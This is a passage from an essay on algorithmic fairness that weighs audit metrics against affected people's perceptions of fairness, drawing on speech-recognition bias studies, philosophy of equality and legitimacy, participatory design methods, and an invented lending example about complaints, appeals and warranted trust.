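The main problem with the metrics-first view is that a metric can measure a disparity but can't show that it is wrongful. Both sides in the COMPAS dispute had correct figures. Hedden's coin example suggests that error rates can differ without any unfairness. Anyone who decides "by the metrics" must first make a moral judgment about which differences matter, so the decision still depends on someone's view of fairness.

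Tong and colleagues write that definitions of fairness "ultimately seek to capture societal beliefs", so they think surveys can help choose between definitions. If definitions did nothing else, relying on metrics would just mean relying on an earlier set of opinions.

But a moral judgment can rest on reasons, and a rating doesn't include any. A lender that chooses to compare false positive rates can explain that denying applicants loans they would have repaid seriously harms people who did nothing to deserve it. Others can then dispute that reason. Even if most people shared the apparent preference of Tong and colleagues' respondents for unequally accurate cancer tests, a hospital would need a much better reason than that to withhold accurate tests from one group.

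The objection therefore shows that a deployer can't rely on metrics alone. It has to defend its choice of metric to the people who will bear the consequences, but it doesn't have to choose the metric they rate highest.

### What speech recognition users know

The case for going by experience starts from the limits of audits:

1. Some systems harm people in ways that the deployer's metrics don't count.
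2. The people harmed are often the only ones who know about it.
3. A deployer that overrides their judgment fails to treat them as equals.
4. So the judgment of the affected group should decide.

The evidence for the first two premises is good. Wenzel et al. (2023) cite a 2020 study in which five large companies' speech recognition systems got 35% of words wrong for Black Americans and 19% for White Americans. Today's systems may do much better, but updated error rates would still leave out what people do after the system mishears them.

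Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African American users to keep a video diary of their experiences with voice technology for two weeks. One participant's phone called the wrong person, and another's message came out meaning the opposite of what the sender intended. Twenty-eight had changed the way they spoke so that the technology would understand them, and 20 reported that this bothered them. The researchers recruited only people who already thought their way of speaking caused errors, so the study can't show how common these experiences are among African Americans generally.

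Liang and Wassink found similar habits in their larger sample. When the technology failed, 83% of participants repeated themselves. One participant described putting on a "white voice" for Apple's Siri, and another felt "inadequate speaking my own first language". Most people sometimes repeat themselves to voice assistants, and the study had no comparison group of mainstream speakers, so it can't show how much of the repetition was due to dialect.

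These adjustments can also distort the metric. Imagine an assistant that misunderstands 30% of requests in one group's usual dialect but only 10% of requests in standard American English. If the group's members switch to standard English for nine requests in ten, their error rate in the company's logs will be 12% (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30%). An audit of the logs would find a gap of two percentage points between them and standard English speakers, although the gap is 20 points when everyone speaks naturally. Members who give up on the assistant don't appear in later logs. The company could repeat the audit every month without discovering that people had switched or quit, but a few interviews would probably reveal it.

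### When identical errors do unequal harm

Equal error rates may also cause unequal harm. In *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?*, Wenzel et al. told 54 Black and 54 White users of voice technology that they were evaluating a new assistant, but a researcher controlled its replies. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a version that got either one or five of its 14 replies wrong. Black and White participants with the same version encountered the same errors.

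| Average rating of the assistant | One error | Five errors |
|---|---|---|
| Black participants | 5.30 | 4.46 |
| White participants | 4.77 | 5.06 |

The extra errors clearly lowered Black participants' ratings, while the small rise among White participants could easily be due to chance. The effects on the two groups differed by 1.13 points (95% interval roughly 0.5 to 1.8). The extra errors also made Black participants more self-conscious and lowered their mood and self-esteem. White participants' self-esteem fell too, but by less.

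Wenzel et al. suggest that being misunderstood reminds Black users of stereotypes about how they speak and of similar experiences with people. If so, a company that equalised its error rates would still leave Black users worse off. But the study was small and measured reactions immediately after a single Zoom session. The researchers also didn't check whether participants in the main experiment believed the assistant was real.

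A defender of metrics can reply that a company could start counting these harms once it knows about them. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which staff at the lending platform Kiva discussed what fairness required of its recommender system. Their concerns went beyond how the system distributed benefits, and the researchers turned them into a set of metrics. This is a good reply to the first premise. But the researchers had to ask people about their concerns before they could develop the metrics, and they asked employees, who may not know everything that borrowers would mention.

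### Credibility, respect and legitimacy

The third premise, about treating people as equals, needs a philosophical defence. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) supplies part of one. Fricker defines "testimonial injustice" as prejudice leading a listener to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. For example, a product manager might hear a complaint about misrecognition and assume, because of the customer's accent, that the customer mumbles. Fricker also describes people who struggle to explain a wrong because their society has no concept for it, as with sexual harassment before the term existed. Speakers who change their dialect for a machine may have a similar problem if the company's complaint form offers only "inaccurate" and "too slow".

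Under Fricker's argument, deployers must take complaints seriously but need not agree with them. A company that properly investigates a customer's complaint and finds it mistaken has still given her the credibility she deserved.

Elizabeth Anderson's essay *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) argues that equality is fundamentally about how people relate to each other, not just about who gets what. She imagines a government agency that compensates people for bad luck and encloses letters telling them they are ugly or untalented. Even if every payment were correct, the agency would be treating its recipients as inferiors. A lender could also treat applicants as inferiors even if its error rates were equal across groups. But the letter would be contemptuous even if a recipient laughed it off, so Anderson's argument is about whether people are treated with respect rather than whether they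 feel respected. Surveying applicants can help to find out whether a lender treats them with respect, but can't settle it.

Legitimacy is a third reason to care about people's judgments. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. Their views of the legitimacy of the police and courts were more closely related to whether they felt fairly treated than to whether they had got what they wanted. People who saw these authorities as legitimate were also more likely to report obeying the law.

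Tyler measured whether people accept an authority, but an authority can win acceptance without deserving it, for example through propaganda. John Rawls set a more demanding standard in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In his well-ordered society, everyone accepts the same principles of justice and knows that others do too, and people have good grounds for believing that their institutions follow those principles. A lender whose reputation depends on applicants not knowing how it decides would fail this test even if its ratings were high.

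English law has a similar idea in the maxim that justice must be seen to be done. It comes from a 1924 case in which magistrates had convicted a motorcyclist of dangerous driving after an accident. Their clerk belonged to a law firm that was acting against the motorcyclist over the same accident, and he withdrew with them while they considered the verdict. The magistrates hadn't consulted him, but the High Court quashed the conviction because his presence looked improper.

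English courts now ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias. Someone who suspects bias only because they don't know the facts isn't an informed observer, so this test doesn't let appearances override facts.

### Mistakes, disagreements and majorities

None of these arguments shows that a decision is fair because the affected group thinks so. People can be wrong about the facts, as when applicants believe an algorithm can't discriminate if it doesn't know their race. They can also have bad values. Even if a survey found wide support for refusing loans to an unpopular minority, that would be no reason to refuse them.

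*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* reports two experiments, one on hiring and one on bail, with 1,193 people in the United States. Participants read about an algorithm that favoured historically privileged groups, one that favoured marginalised groups, or one that treated everyone alike. A control group learned nothing about whom the algorithm favoured. Participants of all political leanings and racial groups generally condemned the algorithm that favoured the privileged and approved of the one that treated everyone alike.

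This is encouraging, but the description made the favouritism obvious. Real discrimination is usually harder to recognise, like the lending model's bias against women's colleges in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues.

People disagreed much more about the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups. In the hiring experiment, liberals rated it about as well as the one that treated everyone alike, while conservatives thought it as unfair as the one that favoured the privileged. In the bail experiment, White participants rated it lower than other participants did. About two-thirds of the whole sample was White, so a sample with a different racial mix could have produced a different average. Telling some participants that the courts or employers had historically discriminated had no detectable effect on their views.

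Members of the same affected group can also disagree. In the diary study, 15 of 28 participants agreed that they had to change their speech because the technology didn't understand people of their race, while nine disagreed, eight of them strongly. Participants interviewed by Binns and colleagues disagreed more deeply. One saw a refused applicant as a victim of a computer that had to generalise from other people, while another thought a system could be "statistically fair" as long as its inferences were accurate.

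Averaging the ratings doesn't resolve such disagreements fairly, because the majority's ratings can hide the harm to a minority. If 800 people rate a system 6 out of 7 and the 200 people it harms rate it 2, the deployer sees a favorable average of 5.2.

### Four uses of perceived fairness

Neither the argument for metrics nor the argument for experience fully supports its conclusion. Metrics can reveal wrongs that nobody notices, but someone has to choose the metrics and defend that choice, and the people affected can be mistaken even though they can report harms that nobody has measured. A deployer combining the two needs to know what it is using people's judgments for, because that determines how much a mistaken judgment should count.

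| Perceived unfairness as... | What the deployer should do | If people are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of unfairness | Look for a fault | It stops counting once the deployer has properly ruled out a fault |
| A harm in itself | Reduce the distress | It still counts, because the distress is real |
| A threat to legitimacy | Justify the system publicly or change it | It counts less if the facts would change their minds |
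| A score to improve | Do whatever raises the rating | It counts just as much |

The last use should be rejected. A lender that treats the rating as a score to improve has as much reason to send applicants a comforting but misleading letter as to correct its errors, and the letter costs less. It also has a reason to survey only the applicants it approved.

The lender can reject this use and keep the other three. It can investigate low ratings as a possible sign of a problem without promising to raise them. It can also try to spare applicants humiliation, and it may still owe them a public justification even if most would have been content without one.

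The lender should want applicants to feel less distress, but how it achieves this matters. A more respectful letter removes a cause of distress, while a misleading one may hide a wrong that the applicant could have challenged. Both letters might raise ratings by the same amount, so the lender can't rely on higher ratings alone to tell them apart.

### Does requiring both create a veto?

Lindermayr and colleagues propose that an algorithmic system is fair only if its fairness can be formally verified at every stage, from data to decision, and the people subject to its decisions judge it fair. This has an advantage over just listening to the public, because a system that fails its audit can't qualify as fair, however highly people rate it. But the second condition also seems to let the people affected veto a system that passes its audit.

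Taken literally, it would let even mistaken perceptions rule out calling a system fair. If enough applicants wrongly suspected an unbiased AI interviewer of prejudice, as some participants in *Skin-Deep Bias* did, the employer couldn't call its system fair.

Lindermayr and colleagues want people to form "informed and well-calibrated judgments" of fairness, which suggests a possible solution. If only informed judgments count, a factual mistake blocks the system only until someone corrects the mistake, much as in the English test for bias. But their framework is at an early stage and doesn't yet specify how much people must know or how many must approve.

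The experiments on hiring and bail suggest that information won't end every disagreement. Some applicants will know all the error rates and still want a person to decide. Their objection deserves more weight when they have no alternative. A borrower may be able to go to another lender, but a welfare applicant has to use the city's system, so the city owes her more of a justification.

A veto also favours whatever the new system would replace, such as Amsterdam's biased caseworkers. Anyone who applies the two conditions to a new system should apply them to the existing process as well.

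Deployers also have a practical reason to care about perceptions, since people may not accept a system they think is unjust. But people can also reject a fair system, so legitimacy is a better basis for the second condition. It supports a weaker requirement than a veto. Widespread objections should delay deployment until the deployer has learned the reasons for them, corrected any factual mistakes, and either changed the system or publicly defended it.

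### Three decision rules compared

The choice of rule matters even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose the lender can replace its loan officers with one of two systems, Ash or Birch, and has tested both on applicants who didn't know about the gap in error rates.

| | Ash | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in false positive rates | 3 points | 9 points |
| Average fairness rating (1 to 7) | 3.2 | 5.4 |

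If both systems wrongly refuse 10% of group A's reliable payers and a higher share of group B's, Ash wrongly refuses 13% of group B's 700 reliable payers and Birch refuses 19%. Birch would therefore wrongly refuse 42 more of them than Ash.

With a weighted sum, the lender converts both figures to a common scale, weights them and adds them up. Suppose a gap of zero scores 1 and a gap of 20 points scores 0, while a rating of 7 scores 1 and a rating of 1 scores 0. Ash then scores 0.85 for its gap and 0.37 for its rating, and Birch scores 0.55 and 0.73. With equal weights, Ash averages 0.61 and Birch 0.64, so the lender chooses Birch.

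But if the lender decides that a gap of 10 points already deserves a score of 0, Ash's average becomes 0.53 and Birch's 0.42, so changing the scale alone makes Ash win.

A weighted sum also lets good ratings offset a larger disparity. On the 20-point scale, raising the average rating by one point makes up for widening the gap by 3.3 points, which could mean 23 more wrongful refusals in group B. The lender might gain that point just by rewriting its letters. It would then be treating perceived fairness as a score to improve, which it had reason to reject.

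With a separate threshold for each figure, a good result on one can't make up for a poor result on the other. If the lender requires a gap of at most 5 points and a rating of at least 4, Ash fails on its rating and Birch on its gap, so the lender keeps its loan officers. If their gap is 12 points and their rating is 4.5, applicants face a larger disparity than they would under either new system. The loan officers would fail the same test, but the lender has to use one of the three to make loans.

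If the metric has strict priority, the lender chooses Ash, the system with the smaller gap, and looks at ratings only to break a tie. It would also choose Ash if Birch's gap were 3.1 points, although a trial with 1,000 applicants from each group couldn't reliably detect such a small difference. Exact ties are so rare that the ratings would almost never matter. Giving strict priority to ratings would be worse, because the lender would choose Birch no matter how many reliable payers the system refused.

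A modified priority rule fits the three legitimate uses of perceived fairness better. The lender first excludes any system whose gap exceeds 5 points, unless the lender can show that the gap has an acceptable cause or that every available alternative is worse. This leaves Ash, whose rating of 3.2 doesn't disqualify it. Before launch, though, the lender has to find out why people dislike it.

The lender's next step depends on the reasons people give. If they find the letters curt, the lender can rewrite them. If they report that Ash misreads irregular earnings, the audit may have missed a fault, and the lender should compare error rates for people with irregular and regular incomes. If they don't want a machine to decide, neither politer letters nor a more accurate system will satisfy them, and the lender has to offer a human decision or explain publicly why it won't. It also has to justify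 the 5-point limit to group B, whose members would bear most of the errors that the limit allows.

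## Methods that use both audits and the judgment of affected people

The lender choosing between Ash and Birch asked applicants for their views only after it had built both systems, so they could object to a system but had no part in deciding how it should treat people. Deployers can also consult people before training a model or while designing it, and can continue to do so after launch.

### Before training: who deserves equal treatment

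Most people can't define fairness precisely, but they can often say whether two particular people deserve the same treatment. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) turns such judgments into constraints on a model. For each pair of people, a panellist can say that the two should be treated alike, that one should do at least as well as the other, or that neither condition is needed. Panellists only compare people, and the model learns from data what decision each person should get.

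The developer then looks for the most accurate model that roughly respects the panel's answers:

minimise the model's error rate, subject to

P(i) − P(j) ≤ γ + αᵢⱼ for each pair in which someone thinks j should do at least as well as i, and

average of (wᵢⱼ × αᵢⱼ) ≤ η

P(i) is the probability that the model gives person i the favourable decision. γ is the gap the developer tolerates in any pair, and αᵢⱼ is the excess above γ. wᵢⱼ is the share of the panel that wants j to do at least as well as i, and η is the maximum allowed average excess, weighted by these shares, over all the comparisons the panel considered.

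Suppose a model approves Ben with probability 0.8 and Ana with probability 0.5, and 60% of the panel think Ana should do at least as well as Ben. If γ is 0.1, the gap of 0.3 exceeds it by 0.2, which becomes 0.12 when weighted by the 60%. If the panel considered four comparisons and the model satisfies the other three, the average is 0.03. A developer who had set η at 0.02 would have to narrow the gap between Ana and Ben to about 0.23.

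Jung and colleagues solve the problem as a game between two programs. One trains a model, and the other raises a penalty on each pair whose limit the model breaks. The first program then retrains with those penalties, and the two repeat these steps for many rounds. The final system is a random mixture of the models from all the rounds. The researchers prove that its error is close to the lowest possible within the limits if the first program finds the best model in each round, but in practice that program uses a shortcut that may not find it.

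The limits apply to probabilities, so Ana and Ben could each have a 60% chance of a loan and still get different decisions. Some applicants would not call that equal treatment.

To test the method, the researchers showed each of 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS records and asked whether a model should treat the two equally. They then trained models using each student's answers as limits. Without limits, the best model was wrong about 32% of the time. Some students' limits reduced accuracy only slightly, while others' brought it closer to that of guessing. The number of limits explained only part of this difference. Among students who set about 16, the models' error rates varied by nearly eight percentage points.

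The students were not defendants, and Jung and colleagues warn against basing policy on their answers. A panel can also share a prejudice, which the model will then reflect. As a partial safeguard, a developer can add ordinary statistical limits, such as a maximum gap in false positive rates, to those drawn from the panel's judgments.

### A weighted vote on food donations

For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year working with the staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations of 412 Food Rescue to design an algorithm that would recommend where each donation should go. The Pittsburgh charity passes surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff had chosen the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations were getting 70% of the donations.

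Participants compared pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and time since the last donation. A program learned a model of each person's preferences from these choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who completed every session, ten felt the learned model represented them better, and five preferred their own rule.

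For each donation, every participant's model ranks the eligible organisations, and the algorithm combines the rankings with a Borda count. With three options, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. Nearly all participants wanted some groups to have more say than others. On average, they gave staff 46 votes out of 100, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11.

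Here is how an invented donation might go if everyone within a group agreed:

| Group | Ranking | Pantry | Shelter | School |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (46 votes) | Pantry, shelter, school | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipient organisations (24) | Shelter, school, pantry | 0 | 48 | 24 |
| Volunteers (19) | School, shelter, pantry | 0 | 19 | 38 |
| Donors (11) | Shelter, pantry, school | 11 | 22 | 0 |
| Total | | 103 | 135 | 62 |

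The shelter wins, although the group with the most votes wanted the pantry.

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the staff's. On the Gini index, where 0 means every organisation gets the same and 100 means one gets everything, inequality fell from 68 to 42. More food went to poorer areas, and the median trip shortened from 6.15 miles to 5.5. Participants also said that being involved made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer.

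So both kinds of fairness improved, but the evidence for perceived fairness comes only from people who had helped to build the algorithm. An organisation that took no part might feel differently, especially if it started getting less food. Staff also still make the final decisions, so a test on old records can't show how often they would follow the recommendations.

The people who eat the food didn't take part. The researchers said these people knew little about how donations reached them and the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests. The vote also favoured the charity, whose three staff members had about 15 votes each, while each participant from a recipient organisation had three. One volunteer, who cared most about poverty and access to food, trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave those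 factors.

*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues that adding up individual preferences isn't enough for democratic control of an algorithm. A loan applicant who wants a person to decide can't express that by ranking Ash above Birch. She needs some power over which options are listed. Amsterdam didn't give the Participation Council that power, and it overrode the council's advice to stop.

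### Agreeing on a metric

Other researchers have asked people to choose the fairness metric itself. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed eight social-work students and four parents about a system that helps staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The system resembled one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, but used synthetic data. For each of five characteristics, including the child's age and the family's race, the researchers asked three questions about what a fair algorithm should do. Participants wanted equal error rates in 66.7% of their answers, equal shares of high-risk predictions in 43.3%, and an algorithm that ignored the characteristic in 41.7%.

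Participants understood the questions about equal error rates differently. Some took a "yes" to mean that equal rates would be enough for fairness, and others that fairness requires them. Still others thought they were being asked whether developers should force the rates to be equal, and said "no" because that could make the system less accurate for one group. The tally doesn't distinguish these views, so it shows less clear support for equal error rates than it seems to. Participants also compared 14 pairs of individual cases and all agreed on only one, in which one allegation was more serious than the other. The interviews recorded the disagreements but didn't produce a common rule.

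In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) tested whether people who disagree about fairness metrics can agree on one. Eighteen people with no background in AI explored a credit-rating model through an interactive display that explained eight metrics. Seven put conditional statistical parity first, which requires equal selection rates across groups among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as having similar savings. Six put counterfactual fairness first, including two who ranked it joint first with another metric. It requires that a decision stay the same if only the applicant's recorded gender, for example, were changed. Nobody's first choice was equal overall selection rates, the main measure in New York's hiring audits.

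Seventeen of them then met in three teams, and each team had to decide unanimously. One team narrowed the options by majority vote, another deadlocked before compromising, and in the third, two members led a debate. All three teams combined conditional statistical parity with at least one metric about individuals. The first team wanted to use its individual metric only when somebody complained. The process produced an agreed standard for judging the model, but the researchers didn't retrain the model to meet it.

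A standard that people agree on can still miss unfairness. If the lender that refused everyone in the southern district treats district as a relevant characteristic, its rule passes both parts of the teams' compromise, because people in the same district get the same decision and changing an applicant's recorded group has no effect. Yet the rule wrongly refuses 50% of group B's reliable payers and 14% of group A's. One participant saw this danger, pointing out that age can affect credit history and employment, so comparing only people who match on these may be unfair. A deployer that adopts a negotiated standard should still check error rates.

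In February 2026, a related team went further and let people write their own tests. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues helped 18 people turn their ideas about fair credit ratings into 47 measurable criteria. Only 15 of the criteria used a standard metric unchanged. Another 18 concerned how the model used information, and most of those would exclude details such as gender or telephone from the model's training data.

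People also wanted to protect groups that audits rarely include, such as unskilled workers and applicants with more than two dependants. They could see immediately whether the model met their criteria, but the study did not combine the criteria or change the model. A lender could still add the suggested groups to its next audit with little extra work, as long as it accounted for the false alarms that come from making many comparisons.

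### Do people understand the metrics?

Negotiating over metrics makes sense only if people understand them. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested this understanding with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. Participants used FairAware, a dashboard that shows how fairly an algorithm suggests vacancies to job seekers. It displays four metrics and combines them into an overall score, with weights the user can change. The researchers invented data on 10,000 candidates and built in biases by age, gender and language fluency.

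Participants chose a characteristic and named the group that fared worst. Forty-two of the 70 named the correct group, and four named a wrong one. Most of the rest gave a vague answer or named the characteristic ("gender") instead of a group ("female"). Nearly everyone who named a group was correct, probably because the dashboard displays the worst scores prominently.

Few participants understood what the scores meant. In a test of how the metrics and the overall score worked, the median result was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards, and the employees did no better than the job seekers. How well people thought they understood the tool was only weakly correlated with their test results (0.26). It was more closely related to whether they had seen fairness metrics before (0.51).

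Verheyden and colleagues say that only time spent on the task significantly predicted whether participants found the right group, although they also report that successful participants were significantly younger. Test results did not predict success.

The researchers conclude that tools like this need comprehension checks. Someone who can point to the worst-off group may look confident and still be unable to weigh one metric against another. They suggest putting short quiz questions inside the tool, with explanations for people who answer incorrectly. They also suggest that group decisions give less weight to the opinions of people who understood less.

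Their own paper shows how easy it is to misread a metric. Its example of a misconception that could mislead a group is the belief that a high impact ratio means an algorithm is fair. But the paper defines the ratio much as New York's hiring audits do, so a high ratio is fairer than a low one.

The format of a comprehension check matters too. Participants in the February 2026 study averaged 88.9% on a quiz about fairness, but the quiz was multiple choice and followed a long session with a researcher's help. Verheyden and colleagues used mostly open questions because people can guess or recognise an answer they couldn't have produced.

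There is a stronger case for explaining the metrics to people than for discounting their opinions. Test results didn't predict who found the worst-off group, so discounting low scorers would have meant ignoring some people who were right. An applicant can also know that a lender misread her payslips without knowing what a false positive rate is. It's reasonable to check that people understand two metrics before they choose between them, but they should be able to report a harm without passing a test.

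### What a cluster of complaints is worth

After launch, applicants can report things that no design workshop could have told the lender. Bayes' rule shows how much a set of complaints should change its mind:

odds of a fault after the complaints = odds before × (chance of these complaints if there is a fault ÷ chance if there isn't)

Suppose the lender launches Ash and thinks there is a 10% chance that Ash misreads irregular earnings and so wrongly refuses people such as seasonal workers. The lender expects six complaints a month about irregular earnings if Ash has this fault and two if it doesn't, and this month it gets six.

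If people complain independently of each other, the chance of exactly six complaints is about 16% with the fault and 1.2% without it, so the fault makes this result about 13 times as likely. This raises the estimated chance of a fault from 10% to 60% (odds of 1:9 become roughly 1.5:1). That easily justifies comparing error rates for regular and irregular earners, though it doesn't prove there is a fault.

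A low rating, or a complaint that says only "this was unfair", is much less useful. Suppose the lender gets about 40 of these a month when the system is sound, and the fault would again add four. If it receives 44, the chance of a fault rises only from 10% to 12%, because the extra four are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Even if the lender noticed the increase, it wouldn't know which applicants to compare.

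These estimates depend on why people complained and on what the lender had reason to expect:

- **A viral post.** Suppose there was a 10% chance that something like this would raise the expected number of complaints to six even if Ash was sound. Six complaints then raise the chance of a fault to 40% instead of 60%.
- **A fault nobody suspected.** If the lender had put the chance at 1% beforehand, six complaints raise it to 12%. A lender that tracks 20 possible faults, each with two complaints expected a month, will see at least one reach six in 28% of months when nothing is wrong.
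- **Silence.** If the lender gets no complaints about irregular earnings, the chance of a fault falls from 10% to 0.2%. But if seasonal workers complain only a tenth as often as it assumed, the chance falls only to 7%.

The last calculation matters most for people who have come to expect bad treatment or don't know how to complain, because a lack of complaints from them is almost no evidence that the system works.

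### Appeals and repeated surveys

An appeal makes the process seem fairer and also lets the lender review the decision. Comparing how often each group's appeals succeed can miss a large disparity.

In the lender's original trial, the system refused 200 people in group A, 80 of them wrongly, and 350 in group B, 140 of them wrongly. Suppose a tenth of the refused applicants in each group appeal, whether or not they would have repaid, and the reviewers always decide correctly. Group A wins eight of its 20 appeals and group B wins 14 of its 35. Both groups win 40% of their appeals, although reliable payers in group B were twice as likely to be refused as those in group A.

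Counting successful appeals per 1,000 applicants shows a difference, with eight in group A and 14 in group B. But if people in group B were half as likely to appeal, they would win only about seven, and group A would seem to have the problem. The lender can avoid this by having someone review a random sample of refusals from each group, including those that nobody appealed. Reviewers can make biased mistakes too, so the lender should occasionally approve a small random sample of the people it would have refused and see who repays.

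Surveys are more useful when the lender repeats them with the same questions. A single average of 4 out of 7 is hard to interpret, but a fall from 5 to 4 after an update suggests something changed. The lender should compare approved applicants with earlier approved applicants, and refused applicants with earlier refused ones. Otherwise, if a refusal lowers a rating by about a point, as it did for the Mechanical Turk workers, raising the approval rate from 65% to 80% would raise the average by about 0.15 points even if the lender treated nobody better.

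### What to do in each of the four cases

The lender can plan before launch for all four combinations of audit result and public reaction:

| | Investigate | Change | Stop using the system if |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disparity, complaints** | Whether the complaints reveal the cause | The cause and, separately, any poor treatment | The gap stays above the limit after a correction |
| **Disparity, no complaints** | The cause, and whether people could have known | The cause, and the way people learn about and challenge decisions | The gap stays above the limit after a correction |
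| **No disparity, complaints** | Groups and outcomes that the audit left out | Whatever the wider audit or people's reasons show to be wrong | The lender finds a serious fault it can't fix, or can't justify the system to people who have no alternative |
| **No disparity, no complaints** | A random sample of refusals | Nothing yet | Later checks find a gap that the lender can't correct |

The lender should correct a disparity just as quickly when nobody has complained about it. It should also offer to reassess the applicants it has already refused, since correcting the model helps only future applicants. While it looks for the cause of the disparity, it can let the system approve people but have a loan officer check every refusal.

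The limit has to allow for chance. Suppose the lender's limit is a 5-point gap in false positive rates, and each audit follows 1,000 applicants from each group. If a system has a true gap of 3 points, like Ash, its measured gap would exceed the limit in about 11% of audits, but in two consecutive audits only about 1% of the time. If the true gap is 9 points, like Birch's, the measured gap would exceed the limit in two consecutive audits about 97% of the time. Waiting for a second audit therefore prevents most false alarms, but if the gap is real, more applicants would be wrongly refused in the meantime. The lender shouldn't wait if the first audit finds a gap far above the limit.

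Before it withdraws a system, the lender also has to check that the replacement doesn't have a larger gap.

Complaints are hardest to resolve when no disparity has been measured. If people say that Ash misreads irregular earnings, the lender should follow about 200 reliable payers with irregular incomes and 200 with regular ones. Samples of that size give a good chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 20% and 10%. If the lender finds no difference that large, it can publish the figures and end that investigation.

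If the audit is clean and nobody complains, the lender can keep using the system, but it should repeat the audit whenever the model or the mix of applicants changes. It should also keep checking a random sample of refusals.

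## When trust in an AI system is warranted

Applicants may come to trust the lender because it keeps checking its refusals and correcting its gaps, or because its app looks professional. A survey would record the same high score in both cases, but their trust would depend on how the lender treats people only in the first case.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of whatever someone trusts. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) defines both in terms of a "contract", meaning something a person expects the system to do. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system if she believes it can keep the contract and accepts the risk that it won't.

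An applicant might trust the lender's system to protect her data but not to have equally low error rates for groups A and B. "Treat people fairly" is too vague to be a useful contract, because no single metric covers everything people mean by fairness. A lender that asks whether people trust its system to be fair should therefore specify what kind of fairness it is promising.

Reliance is a matter of behavior. A loan officer relies on the system when she follows its recommendation, whatever she thinks of it, and a welfare applicant may have to depend on a system she distrusts. Some philosophers also distinguish trust from reliance by commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes Hawley's example of someone who depends on a colleague for lunch. If the colleague never committed to bringing it, that is only reliance, and the colleague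 betrays no one by stopping. On this view, applicants can rely on software but trust only the lender, which can make promises.

### Trust that depends on the system

Jacovi and colleagues define warranted trust as trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. If someone made the system worse at keeping its contract, warranted trust would fall. Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface. Making the model's predictions worse would not change the interface, so the user's trust would not fall. This trust is unwarranted even if the model is good, although in that case it does no harm.

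Warranted trust has to meet a stricter standard than reasonable trust. Well-funded teams tend to build both better models and better interfaces, so a polished interface is some evidence of quality. But a deployer can easily polish the interface without improving the model.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long made a similar argument about public institutions. "More trust is not an intelligent aim", she says in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, because people should trust the trustworthy and no one else. Savers who gave their money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. In another lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she points out that misplaced trust can still be valuable to people who dupe others.

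Suppose the contract is that the lender wrongly refuses similar shares of reliable payers in both groups. Trust and distrust can then each be warranted or unwarranted:

| | Warranted | Unwarranted |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | An applicant trusts the lender because a sound audit found a small gap, and she would have heard about a large one | She trusts it because she got the loan, because its letters are polite, or because she pictures AI as White |
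| **Distrust** | She distrusts it because a sound audit found that it wrongly refuses group B's reliable payers at twice group A's rate | She distrusts a system with no such gap because it refused her friend |

People with unwarranted distrust may still have good reasons for it. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) note in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that groups that have faced discrimination may reasonably distrust signals that others accept. If banks have misled an applicant's community before, a new lender can't expect her to believe its fairness statement, even if it is true.

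### A test for warranted trust

Jacovi and colleagues suggest measuring people's trust, changing how trustworthy the system really is, and measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

The lender shouldn't make its system worse for real applicants, but it could run the test with volunteers who file practice applications. They need something to lose, since trust involves risk, so the lender could pay them for each approval. It would randomly assign them to Ash, which has a 3-point gap in false positive rates, or Birch, which has a 9-point gap, and to a courteous or a curt letter. The results might look like this:

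| Average trust (1 to 7) | Ash, 3-point gap | Birch, 9-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Courteous letter | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Curt letter | 4.2 | 4.1 |

Tripling the gap in error rates lowers trust in the lender by 0.1 points, while making its letter to applicants less courteous lowers trust by a full point. Hardly any of this trust is warranted if people are trusting the lender to keep error rates equal, but much of it is warranted if they are trusting it to treat applicants courteously, because a ruder lender would lose that trust.

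If the volunteers' ratings varied as much as the Mechanical Turk workers' did, the lender would need about 3,500 volunteers per system to reliably detect a difference of 0.1 points, but only about 220 to detect a difference of 0.4.

As with repeated surveys, the lender should compare people who got the same result. Volunteers should receive exactly the information that real applicants get, since people can't adjust their trust in response to a gap they haven't heard about. If trust changes only when the letter includes the audit figure, the lender needs to publish the figure.

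### Does seeming fair raise trust?

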